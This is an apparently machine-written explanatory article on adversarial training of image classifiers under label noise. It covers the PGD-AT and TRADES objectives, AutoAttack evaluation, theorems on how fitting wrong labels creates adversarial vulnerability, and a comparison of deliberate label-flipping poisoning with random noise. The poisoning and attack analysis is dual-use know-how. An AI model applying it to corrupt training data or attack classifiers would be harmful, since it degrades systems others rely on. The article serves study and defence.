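# Adversarial training on mislabelled data: effects on robustness and the decision boundary

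## What mislabelled data and adversarial training are

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models, especially image classifiers, resistant to small malicious changes in their inputs. For each training example, it searches for the nearby version on which the model does worst, then adjusts the model to give that version the example's recorded label. The method assumes the label is correct, but many labels in real datasets are wrong. Annotators confuse similar things, and labels gathered from the web repeat errors from their source pages. Researchers call these errors label noise, and the share of labels that are wrong is the noise rate, η.

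### Classifiers, boundaries and adversarial examples

Most experiments on this subject use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. A classifier for these images is a function, usually a neural network, that computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the two highest scores are equal. When an input crosses this boundary, the prediction changes, for example from cat to dog.

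Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example. For an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c, an adversarial example is another valid image that lies within a distance ε of x and that the classifier assigns to a different class. ε is called the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 the distance is usually the largest change to any single colour value (the ℓ∞ distance), and the usual budget is 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this budget for their CIFAR-10 experiments, and later work kept it. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust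 classifiers.

The allowed changes form a small box around each image. A simple boundary can put every image on the correct side and still cut through many of the boxes, and wherever it does, an adversarial example exists. Keeping whole boxes on the correct side takes a more complicated boundary, and, as Mądry and colleagues found, a larger network. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the same idea into an equation:

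adversarial risk = natural error + boundary error

Adversarial risk is the probability that some allowed perturbation of a random input leads to a wrong prediction. Natural error is the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. A wrong label can increase either error term in the equation. It can make the classifier err on clean images, or it can move the boundary closer to images that the classifier still gets right, which lowers robustness but hardly changes natural accuracy.

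### The min-max objective and one step of the attack

Standard training picks the network's weights θ to make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label y. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at x by the worst loss within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

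The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation is training against that attack. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update several times:

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, α is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Their CIFAR-10 recipe uses seven steps of size 2 from a random starting point, with a budget of 8.

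Suppose a colour value is 120 in the original image and earlier steps have raised it to 127. Backpropagation determines whether raising or lowering each of the 3,072 colour values would increase the network's loss on the current perturbed image. If raising this value would increase the loss, the step takes it to 129. The budget allows only 112 to 128, so the projection sets it to 128. All the other values move at the same time. After the seventh step, the training algorithm updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent on the perturbed image, again with the label y. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

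Both the attack and the weight update use the label y, so a wrong label spoils both. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". Early in training, the network may well predict cat. PGD raises the loss for "dog", so it moves the image further from the dogs and can produce an even more typical cat. The weight update then trains the network to classify that image as "dog". With the correct label, the attack would have moved the image towards the boundary, where the network is actually weak. Once the network has fitted the wrong label and predicts dog, the attack moves the image towards the nearest region where the prediction is different, often the correct class, and the update trains the network to predict "dog" there too. *FrameShield* (2025), a study of abnormal events in video, similarly argues that when an abnormal clip is labelled "normal", adversarial training amplifies the traits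 that make it abnormal, and the mismatch between clip and label persists through training.

### PGD-AT and TRADES

Two versions of adversarial training recur throughout the literature on label noise, and they treat the label differently. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nrat*, write their losses side by side. With h(x) for the network's output probabilities, CE for cross-entropy and KL for the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they agree), the losses for one example are:

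PGD-AT: CE(h(x′), y), where x′ maximises CE(h(x′), y)

TRADES: CE(h(x), y) + β · KL(h(x) ‖ h(x′)), where x′ maximises the KL term

PGD-AT uses the min-max objective alone. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, fits the label only on the clean image. Its second term penalises any change of prediction within the perturbation budget, whatever that prediction is. The weight β balances the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

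Only PGD-AT uses the label to build the perturbation. The TRADES attack compares the network's output at x with its output at x′ without using y, which Zhang and colleagues saw as an advantage because images without labels can help to estimate the second term. A wrong label can therefore misdirect the TRADES attack only indirectly. The first term fits the wrong label at x, and once the prediction there has changed to "dog", the second term spreads that prediction over the whole box around the photograph.

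This difference affects training on random labels, the extreme case of label noise. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), PGD-AT failed to converge on random labels, while TRADES reached nearly 100% training accuracy, although the two perform similarly on true labels.

### Kinds of label noise

The standard way to describe label noise is a transition matrix T. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey, define the main types through this matrix. Under symmetric noise with K classes, a label stays correct with probability 1 − η, and each of the other K − 1 classes receives an equal share, η/(K − 1). Under asymmetric noise some wrong classes are likelier than others. Chen and colleagues, for example, swap truck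 with automobile, bird with airplane, deer with horse, and cat with dog. The row of the matrix for trucks then looks like this:

| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Label "truck" | Label "automobile" | Each of the other eight labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, η = 40% | 60% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Asymmetric, 40% of trucks swapped | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Human annotators | varies with the label set | about 25–30% | far lower, roughly even |

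Rates for symmetric and asymmetric noise are not always comparable. Those four pairs don't include frogs or ships, so flipping 40% of the labels within each pair mislabels only 32% of the whole training set.

The last row comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), for which Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR training images. They found that images from most classes were often mislabelled as one or a few similar classes, and rarely and evenly as the rest. The matrix leaves out differences between images of the same class, such as some trucks being harder to recognise than others. To test whether these differences affected the errors, they sorted the images of each true class into five clusters by visual features and compared the labelling errors across clusters. If errors depended on the class alone, the clusters would show about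 the same pattern, as they did for artificial noise with the same average matrix. For human labels, the patterns differed between clusters, with a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶.

### How common wrong labels are

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists the noise rates of the datasets that researchers now use most. CIFAR-10N, the human labels for CIFAR-10, comes in several sets, three of which are 9.0%, 17.2% and 40.2% wrong. All three sets come from the same annotations, in which three workers labelled each image. The 9.0% set uses the majority vote, the 17.2% set uses one worker's answer, and the 40.2% set uses a wrong answer wherever any of the three workers gave one. The 40.2% set is a useful stress test, but it overstates how often a single person errs.

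In CIFAR-100N, which has 100 finer classes and one worker per image, 40.2% of the labels are wrong even without any such selection. Some of these errors are debatable. Wei and colleagues found photographs of a man holding a flatfish where the official label is "flatfish" and the worker chose "man". In Food-101N, a set of food photographs labelled from the web, 18.4% of the labels are wrong. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower estimate, an average of 3.3%, for widely used machine-learning benchmarks.

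A single rate also does not show which errors occur. Lin and colleagues describe a case in Kenyan wildlife monitoring where wrong species labels inflated a measure of biodiversity by 65%. Confusing two common species would have changed little, but labelling cattle as lions adds a rare animal that is not there.

### Measuring accuracy

Experiments on label noise train a classifier on noisy labels and test it on clean ones. Researchers usually start from a dataset they trust and corrupt only the training labels, so they know exactly which are wrong. Chen and colleagues explain that the test labels have to stay clean because errors in them would confound the measurement. If 40% of the test labels were wrong, a perfect classifier would score about 60%, and a classifier that had learned the annotators' habit of labelling trucks as automobiles would get credit for repeating it. Accuracy on the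 noisy training set can't replace accuracy on a clean test set, because it counts every memorised error as correct.

Researchers measure two kinds of accuracy on the clean test set. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under attack. Robust accuracy means little unless the attack is known. Mądry and colleagues tested a single CIFAR-10 network, which scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under an attack with one gradient step, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so every robust accuracy figure is an upper limit on the true robustness.

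PGD can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness. When a network gives its prediction a probability very close to one, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing a single prediction. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to close such loopholes. It combines four attacks:

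- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size
- the same attack with a loss that rescaling the scores does not affect
- an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction
- a random search that uses no gradients

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein retested 49 deterministic models and found that robust accuracy was lower than published in 48 of them, and more than ten points lower in 13. It fell from 47.0% to 44.0% for Mądry's model, from 56.4% to 53.1% for TRADES, and from 31.4% to zero for another defence.

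The choice of attack can also change conclusions about label noise. With 40% symmetric noise, Chen and colleagues found that TRADES led PGD-AT by 6.8 points under twenty-step PGD (54.8% accuracy against 48.0%), but by only 1.3 points under AutoAttack (45.7% against 44.4%). *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, notes that TRADES has misleading gradients in some settings, which is a reason to give more weight to the AutoAttack results for TRADES.

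### Resistance or harm?

Papers disagree on whether adversarial training resists wrong labels or is especially vulnerable to them. Song and colleagues report that it makes networks more robust to label noise, while *FrameShield* argues that wrong labels do even more damage under adversarial training than under standard training. The PGD-AT results of Chen and colleagues give some support to both views, and show that the answer depends at least on when training stops. At its best point in training, the network with 40% symmetric noise reached 44.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.4% for a network with clean labels. By the end of training, after robust overfitting (a late fall in robust test accuracy while training accuracy still rises), accuracy had fallen to 26.7% with noisy labels and 41.8% with clean ones.

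## How fitting a wrong label makes nearby inputs easy to attack

The harm a wrong label does depends on whether the network fits it, and under standard training the network usually does. Large networks often interpolate noisy data, meaning that they reach zero training error by fitting every label, including the wrong ones. Interpolation often reduces natural accuracy surprisingly little, and researchers call such cases benign overfitting. However, it can still remove almost all of the network's robustness, as a small example shows.

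Suppose the inputs fall into 100 equally likely clusters. All inputs in a cluster have the same true class, and any two are less than ε apart. The training set has 10,000 examples, about 100 per cluster, and each label is wrong with probability 5%. A cluster then has about five wrong labels on average, and the probability that it has none is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

Any classifier that fits all 10,000 labels has to predict "dog" for a training image of a cat that is mislabelled "dog". Every other cat in that image's cluster lies within ε of it, so an attacker can make the classifier predict "dog" for any of those cats by changing its image into the mislabelled one. On average, 99.4% of all inputs are open to this attack. The natural error can still be zero, because the classifier may be right everywhere except at about 500 isolated training points, and a new input almost never coincides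 with one of them. In that case, nearly all of the adversarial risk is boundary error.

### A theorem for clustered data

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this argument into a theorem about data with two classes. It uses the following quantities:

- ζ is a finite set of centres, and |ζ| is their number. Around each centre lies a ball of radius ε/2, so any two points in the same ball are at most ε apart. Each ball contains inputs of only one true class.
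- c₁ is a lower bound on the probability that a random input falls in at least one of the balls.
- c₂, which is no larger than c₁, makes sure that no ball is too rare: each has a probability of at least c₂/|ζ|.
- η is the noise rate. Each label flips independently with this probability.
- m is the number of training examples.
- δ is the probability of an unlucky training set for which the conclusion fails. (It has nothing to do with the perturbation δ in the min-max objective.)

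The theorem requires

m ≥ (|ζ| / (η c₂)) · log(|ζ| / δ)

where log is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m labels then has an adversarial risk of at least c₁ at budget ε.

The proof uses the fact that a random training example lands in a given ball and gets a wrong label with probability at least ηc₂/|ζ|. The probability that none of the m examples does so is at most (1 − ηc₂/|ζ|)^m, which is less than exp(−ηc₂m/|ζ|). For the required m, this is at most δ/|ζ|. Summing over all |ζ| balls, the probability that some ball has no wrong label is at most δ. If every ball has one, an attacker can reach a fitted wrong label from any input in the balls.

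In the example with 100 clusters, c₁ and c₂ are both 1. With η = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 15,200 training examples. This is more than the 10,000 in the example because the theorem requires every cluster to contain a mislabelled training example. With 10,000, there is about a 45% chance that at least one cluster has none, although this hardly changes the total risk.

The proof assumes only that the classifier fits the training labels, so it applies to a neural network, a nearest-neighbour rule or a lookup table. It also shows that the share of wrong labels matters less than their number. Halving the noise rate η only doubles the number of training examples needed for the full damage, and a larger dataset with the same noise rate leaves fewer balls without a wrong label. More data normally helps a classifier, but it also gives one that interpolates noisy labels more mislabelled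 points near which it can be attacked.

### A theorem for any distribution

Real data don't come in pure clusters of similar probability. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, by Paleka and Sanyal (2022), contains the first theorem that links label noise to adversarial risk for every data distribution. Choose any region C of the input space, and let μ(C) be the probability that a random input falls in it. Let N be the covering number of C, the smallest number of balls of radius ε/2 that together cover it. If

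m ≥ (8N / (μ(C) η)) · log(2N / δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m labels has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4.

The factor of a quarter comes from dropping the two assumptions about the balls, as a proof sketch shows. We divide C into N cells, each inside one ball, so that any two points in a cell are at most ε apart. Some cells may be so improbable that no training example lands in them, so we ignore every cell with a probability below μ(C)/2N. Since there are only N cells, this removes at most half of μ(C). The remaining cells may contain both cats and dogs, and a cat labelled "dog" makes only the cats around it easy to attack. We therefore count only the more common class in each cell, which removes at most half of what remains. This leaves a total probability of at least μ(C)/4, with at least μ(C)/4N in each remaining cell. As before, with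 enough examples, every remaining cell contains a wrongly labelled member of its more common class.

For N = 100, η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and μ(C) = 1, the formula gives 8,000 × log 4,000, or about 66,000 training examples, which is enough to guarantee that at least 25% of inputs are open to attack. With the same η and δ, the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues requires only about 7,600 examples for every input to be open to attack, provided that the 100 balls are pure and equally likely. Both theorems assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but human annotators are more likely to mislabel some inputs than others.

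### Why the guarantee does not reach images

The number of training images the theorem requires depends on N, which is enormous for images. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, has 784 grey pixels per image. Let each pixel range from 0 to 1, and let the attacker change each by at most 0.2. A ball of radius ε/2 is then a cube of side 0.2. Five such cubes fit along each axis, so covering the whole space of images takes 5^784 of them, or about 10^548. Paleka and Sanyal give 10^784, but that is the count for cubes of side 0.1. The correction makes no practical difference, because with 10% noise the theorem would still need about 10^553 training images.

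C can be a region that contains only plausible digits, which fill a tiny part of the whole space, so its covering number is much smaller. But the argument still requires a mislabelled training image within ε of the image under attack. Two different handwritten digits almost always differ by more than 0.2 in at least one pixel, for instance where the edge of a stroke falls differently. In a dataset of realistic size, hardly any test image has even a correctly labelled training image within ε.

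A better proof can't remove this obstacle for classifiers in general, because Paleka and Sanyal show that their result is almost tight, using data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. A classifier that is right everywhere except at the mislabelled training points is vulnerable only at inputs within ε of one of those points. On a sphere of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, less than 10^−31 of the surface lies within a distance of 0.5 of any given point. With a million training examples and 10% noise, the 100,000 wrong labels make less than 10^−26 of the surface vulnerable, so the classifier fits every wrong label and is still almost perfectly robust. The number of wrong labels would have to grow exponentially with the dimension before the vulnerable share became noticeable.

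No known training method produces such a classifier for photographs, and building one would require knowing the true class of every input. But the fact that one can exist proves that interpolation alone does not make an image classifier vulnerable. If networks that fit wrong labels turn out to be vulnerable with ordinary amounts of data, the cause must be how they fit those labels.

### Experiments on MNIST

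Sanyal and colleagues ran two experiments with standard training. The first, toy-MNIST, used one image of a 0 and one of a 1. They generated each of the 4,000 training examples by copying one of the two images at random and adding independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every pixel. Then they flipped a share η of the labels. They trained a four-layer fully connected network, aiming for zero training error, and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 64/255, about 0.25.

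The outcome depended on σ². When it was small, all copies of the same digit were nearly identical, and the network could not give them different labels. Training error stayed high, while test error and adversarial error stayed low. When σ² was larger, the pixel noise made each image distinctive enough for the network to memorise its label. Training error fell to zero, test error rose, and adversarial error rose more. At σ² = 1, test error stayed very close to zero over a range of label noise rates even though adversarial error jumped. This suggests that memorisation caused the harm, since the same wrong labels did little harm to networks that could not fit them.

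The second experiment used all of MNIST and a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained for 60 epochs. Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to a fraction η of the training images. About one random label in ten is right by chance, so the true noise rate was slightly below η. They attacked the network with 20 steps of PGD at several perturbation budgets. As η increased, adversarial error rose sharply and natural error rose much more slowly. The results hardly varied between runs.

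To see where the adversarial examples came from, Sanyal and colleagues took the toy-MNIST network's internal representation of each image, the activations just before the last layer, and projected it onto two dimensions. After 20 training iterations, the network separated the correctly labelled zeros and ones well but had not yet fitted the mislabelled images, and there were few adversarial examples. By iteration 160, it had fitted all the wrong labels, and there were many more adversarial examples, most of them clustered around mislabelled training images. For example, zeros that the attack caused the network to classify as "1" lay close to zeros labelled "1" in the training set. Stopping at iteration 20 would have avoided much of this increase, and Sanyal and colleagues suggest this as a reason why early stopping works as a defence.

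The paper presents the projection as support for its theorem. The general mechanism matches, but the images are too far apart in pixel space for the theorem to predict anything here. At σ² = 1, two noisy copies of the same digit typically differ by more than 4 at the pixel where they differ most, and the attacker may change a pixel by only 0.25. Even if pixel values were clipped to the range from 0 to 1, the gap would be about four times that limit, so no allowed perturbation could turn one copy into another. The adversarial examples were close to the mislabelled images in the network's representation but far from them in pixel space. Fitting a wrong label had changed the network's predictions well outside the ε-ball around that image.

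### How a classifier fits a wrong label

The two theorems hold for every interpolating classifier, so they can't guarantee more damage than label noise does to the least vulnerable one, which errs only at isolated points. Real learning methods may not be able to produce that classifier. Paleka and Sanyal therefore examine inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to choose some of the functions that fit the data over others, and find that it can amplify the effect of label noise.

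Their example uses classifiers with T-shaped decision regions. To fit one wrong label, such a classifier has to give the wrong class to a whole T, which makes every input within ε of any part of the T vulnerable. As a rough calculation, let the inputs fill a square of side 1, and let ε be 0.01 in each direction. A wrong label fitted only at an isolated point exposes a square of area 0.0004. If the bar of the T runs across the whole square of inputs, the bar alone exposes a strip of area 0.02, which is fifty times as much. Exposing every input takes at least 2,500 isolated wrong labels, but only 50 well-placed bars. In higher dimensions the gap can be far larger.

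Another construction by Sanyal and colleagues shows that inductive bias can also protect a classifier. The inputs lie on a number line, each within a quarter of a whole number. The true class depends on whether an odd number of certain binary digits of the nearest whole number are 1. One family of classifiers assigns intervals on the line to class 1. It can fit any wrong label by adding or removing a single point, which leaves the natural error at zero. But with enough noisy data, every classifier in this family that fits all the labels has an adversarial risk of at least 10%, however small the budget. The second family consists only of rules about binary digits, which give all inputs near a whole number the same class and so cannot single out one mislabelled example. The rule that best fits the noisy data predicts the true class even for mislabelled training examples, and has zero natural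 error and zero adversarial risk for any budget below a quarter.

Neural networks could resemble either the T-shaped classifiers or the digit rules. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that the networks' inductive bias makes them vulnerable after fitting far fewer wrong labels than the general theorem requires. The toy-MNIST results support this conjecture, but Paleka and Sanyal did not prove it, and no one appears to have proved or refuted it since.

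### What has been proved for regression

The closest results concern regression, where the label is a number and label noise is an error added to it. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies linear models with more features than training examples. Many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly in this setting, and the usual choice is the shortest. A linear model predicts the dot product of the input and the coefficient vector, so an attacker who can move the input a distance ε can shift the prediction by up to ε times the vector's length. A model with a longer coefficient vector is therefore less robust.

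Suppose each input has a few informative features and a million weak ones, and that the weak part of each input has length 1. With so many weak features, the weak parts of two different inputs are almost perpendicular. The model can therefore fit the error in one label by adding a small multiple of that example's weak part to its coefficients, which barely affects its other predictions. With 10,000 training examples and label errors of about 0.1, these additions together change the prediction for a new input by only about 0.01. But because the additions are almost perpendicular, their squared lengths sum to about 10,000 × 0.1² = 100, so the vector they add up to has length about 10. An attacker who moves the input by 0.1 along this vector shifts the prediction by about 1, which is 100 times the change without an attack.

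Hao and Zhang proved that this happens in general under the conditions for benign overfitting, unless the noise is very small. As the number of examples grows, the error on clean inputs goes to zero while the adversarial error goes to infinity. If there is no noise, the shortest exact fit is never longer than the true coefficient vector and the model stays robust, so fitting noise is the whole cause in this setting. The standard remedy, a penalty on long coefficient vectors, does not solve the problem because, under some further conditions, any penalty strong enough to keep the adversarial error bounded also makes the error on clean inputs shrink much more slowly.

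The main result also extends to two-layer networks, which brings it close to the conjecture. The extension applies only to very wide networks whose weights stay near their random starting values, so that they behave almost like linear models. It also requires inputs with far more dimensions than there are training examples. CIFAR-10 falls outside the theorem because it has far fewer colour values per image than training images, and because its labels are classes.

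In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) made no assumption about the model. They studied the lowest adversarial error any method can achieve when the true function is smooth but the method must fit every noisy label closely. This requirement adds a term to the error that depends on the largest label error among the training examples within ε of an input. When training examples this close are rare, the term is proportional to nε^d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of dimensions. The quantity nε^d is roughly the expected number of training examples within ε of an input. Once this number reaches about one, the adversarial error no longer goes to zero, and beyond that point it grows as more data are added.

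Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size and show it in a simulation with a single input variable and a budget of 0.1. When they increased the training set from 80 to 300 examples, adversarial error fell from 0.19 to 0.12 for a smoothing method that does not interpolate, but rose from 1.23 to 2.25 for a related method that passes through every data point.

They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel consumption of cars from their weight and horsepower. The data came from 300 cars and had natural noise but no added noise. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, as the network fitted the training data more closely, its error on unperturbed test data rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while its error under attack more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04. With seven input variables instead of two, the error under attack grew less, as the formula predicts. If the cars were spread evenly over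 the range of inputs, about 12 would lie within reach of a given input in two dimensions, but only about 0.004 in seven.

Peng and Yang conclude that no network that nearly interpolates its training data can be optimally robust, whatever its architecture. Their formula makes this much less of a concern for images. If images are spread evenly, the expected number of training images within reach of a test image at the usual CIFAR-10 budget is far below 10^−3000, so the extra term nearly vanishes. The covering number presents the same obstacle for classification. Hao and Zhang avoid it because a linear model can't confine a correction to the neighbourhood of one example. Any proof for deep networks on images will probably have to show that these networks can't do so either.

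### Vulnerability without label noise

Wrong labels are only one cause of adversarial examples. Sanyal and colleagues point out that networks are much more vulnerable in practice than memorised label noise alone could make them, and that removing the wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. They identify the kind of decision boundary that standard training favours as a second cause.

The demonstration uses data with no wrong labels. The inputs lie in small discs in the plane. One class has discs centred on (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on, and the other has discs one unit to the right of each. A straight diagonal line separates the two classes, but it passes so close to the discs that a small perturbation can push some inputs across it. A staircase-shaped boundary stays farther from every disc, so no perturbation of that size can push any input across it. The proof guarantees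 only that the straight line leaves more than 0.05% of inputs open to attack, so it shows that the effect exists but not that it is large.

Sanyal and colleagues found more practical evidence in an experiment on CIFAR-100, which groups its 100 fine classes into broader ones. They trained one network directly on the broad classes and another on the fine classes, adding up the second network's scores within each broad class. Both networks were trained on the same images, without adversarial training, and given the same test. The network trained on the fine classes had a lower adversarial error at every perturbation size they tried. Its more detailed labels forced it to draw boundaries within broad classes as well as between them.

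## Why random, human and malicious labelling errors do different damage

The theorems for classifiers assume that label errors are spread evenly. But human annotators tend to mislabel blurry or unusual images, and an attacker who tampers with a training set can choose where wrong labels do the most harm. Fitting a wrong label at an isolated point makes only the inputs around it vulnerable, and some regions contain far more inputs than others. Two datasets with the same noise rate can therefore produce very different adversarial risks.

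### Random flipping against a poisoner

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. Flipping a few labels can greatly increase the error of a simple model such as logistic regression, but the natural accuracy of neural networks is surprisingly hard to reduce this way. On some datasets, carefully chosen flips reduce it about as much as random ones. Paleka and Sanyal studied whether malicious errors also increase adversarial risk only about as much as random ones, and framed the question as a two-player game.

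The poisoner adds N = ηm wrongly labelled examples to a training set of m and may place them at any inputs that can occur in the data. The random flipper draws T training examples from the data distribution and flips each label with probability η. If T = m, the flipper also produces ηm wrong labels on average. Both are scored by the share of inputs within the perturbation budget of a wrongly labelled example, because any classifier that fits the labels is open to attack at those inputs.

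The previous section described 100 equally likely clusters, in which any two inputs in the same cluster are less than ε apart. With 1,000 training examples and 10% noise, 100 labels are wrong. A poisoner can put one wrong label in each cluster and so expose every input. Random flips sometimes fall in the same cluster, so they reach only about 63 clusters and expose about 63% of inputs.

The number of wrong labels the random flipper needs to reach all 100 clusters follows from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect every coupon in a set. The first wrong label always hits a new cluster. When half the clusters are left, hitting a new one takes two wrong labels on average, and hitting the last one takes 100. The expected total is about 519 wrong labels, which requires roughly 5,200 training examples instead of 1,000. For N clusters the total grows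 like N log N, so random placement increases the number of wrong labels needed by only a logarithmic factor.

The theorem extends this argument to any data distribution. Let R be the share of inputs that the poisoner can expose at budget ε. If the random flipper has

T = (2m / R) · log(N / δ)

training examples and twice the perturbation budget, then with probability at least 1 − δ random flipping exposes at least R/2 of the inputs.

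The budget doubles because a random wrong label may land near the edge of a region of radius ε, up to 2ε from inputs on the far side. A poisoner can put the label at the centre, where a budget of ε exposes the whole region. The factor of a half comes from ignoring regions too improbable for random examples to hit, as in the covering argument for the general theorem.

Dividing by R matters when dense regions contain few of the inputs. Suppose 100 clusters contain 1% of inputs, and the other 99% are spread so thinly that a wrong label among them exposes almost nothing. A poisoner with 100 wrong labels can put one in each cluster and expose 1% of inputs. If 100 labels are flipped at random, only one lands in a cluster on average, so random flipping does about a hundredth of the damage. The theorem therefore requires 100 times as much data as it would if R were 1.

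Paleka and Sanyal conclude that random noise is almost as harmful as the worst poisoning. That is a fair summary for low-dimensional data, but doubling the budget is a large concession in high dimensions. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a ball of twice the radius has about 10^925 times the volume. The score also omits damage that a network's inductive bias causes farther from the mislabelled examples, which is probably most of the damage for images. An attacker who exploited that bias might do much more damage than random flipping, by a wider margin than the theorem suggests.

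### The same noise rate in common and rare inputs

Even if random noise is close to the worst case, other kinds of noise can be much milder. Paleka and Sanyal prove this for long-tailed data, in which many rare types of input together make up a substantial share of the data. A set of bird photographs, for example, might include thousands of pictures of pigeons and sparrows, but only a few each of hundreds of unusual species, poses and camera angles.

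In one construction, the inputs lie on a number line in separate intervals of length 0.5, with gaps of 0.5 between them. Half of the inputs are spread evenly over A common intervals and the other half over B rare ones, where B is much larger than A. The true class is 0 everywhere. One dataset has label noise at rate η throughout. The other has noise at rate 2η in the rare intervals and none in the common ones, so its overall noise rate is also η.

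Let A = 10 and η = 10%, and suppose the training set has 1,000 examples, so each dataset contains about 100 wrong labels. Let ε be just under 0.5, so a wrong label exposes nearly all of its own interval and nothing in the next. With evenly spread noise, each common interval receives about five wrong labels and has a 0.7% chance of receiving none. Nearly all common inputs, which make up half of all inputs, are then open to attack. If the noise is confined to the rare intervals, the 100 wrong labels expose at most 100 of them. The table gives the adversarial risk of the least vulnerable classifier that fits every label. This classifier errs only at the mislabelled points.

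| Number of rare intervals, B | Noise spread evenly | Noise only in rare intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.5% |

With 10,000 rare intervals, moving the errors into them reduces the adversarial risk a hundredfold without changing the noise rate. In general, when the training set is just large enough to put wrong labels throughout the common intervals, evenly spread noise gives every interpolating classifier an adversarial risk of at least 1/8. With noise only in the rare intervals, the lowest achievable risk is roughly proportional to A/B.

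Evenly spread noise harms every classifier that fits the labels, but the second result shows only that some of these classifiers are unharmed by noise in the tail. A classifier that changes its predictions over a wide area to fit each wrong label could still be vulnerable on common inputs.

The protection also depends on the size of the training set. With a million examples instead of 1,000, and still 10,000 rare intervals, each rare interval would receive about ten wrong labels. Almost every rare input would then be open to attack, and the adversarial risk would be 50% again. Rare inputs are therefore protected only if the training set contains few examples like them.

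### Human errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

To compare human errors with random ones, Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks, a standard image architecture, on three versions of each CIFAR training set. The first had the original labels. The second had the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected, about 9% of which were wrong for CIFAR-10 and 40% for CIFAR-100. The third had random errors (symmetric noise) at the same rates. They trained every network until it fitted its labels, then attacked it with PGD at a range of perturbation budgets.

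Symmetric noise led to a higher adversarial risk than human noise on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

"Almost as robust" does not mean robust, because standard training leaves networks with very little robustness at the usual budget of 8/255, even when all labels are correct. It means that a risk that was already high rose only slightly. The comparison also used the mildest set of human labels for CIFAR-10, the majority vote, and left out the harder set, in which 40% of the labels are wrong.

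Networks fit human labelling errors, so a failure to fit them can't explain why these errors do less damage. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorise human errors more easily than artificial ones, probably because people tend to mislabel ambiguous images. Li, Fan and colleagues found that pretrained networks eventually fit 99–100% of wrong labels, including human ones.

For natural accuracy, the ranking can reverse, with human errors doing more damage than artificial ones. Wei and colleagues compared human labels with artificial labels that had the same transition matrix but placed the errors at random within each class. Under standard training on CIFAR-10, the majority-vote human labels reduced test accuracy by 5.2 points compared with clean labels, while the matching artificial labels reduced it by 0.8. For the set with 40% wrong labels, the losses were 15.2 points with human labels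 and 6.2 with artificial ones. On CIFAR-100 the losses were nearly equal, at 21.2 and 20.0 points.

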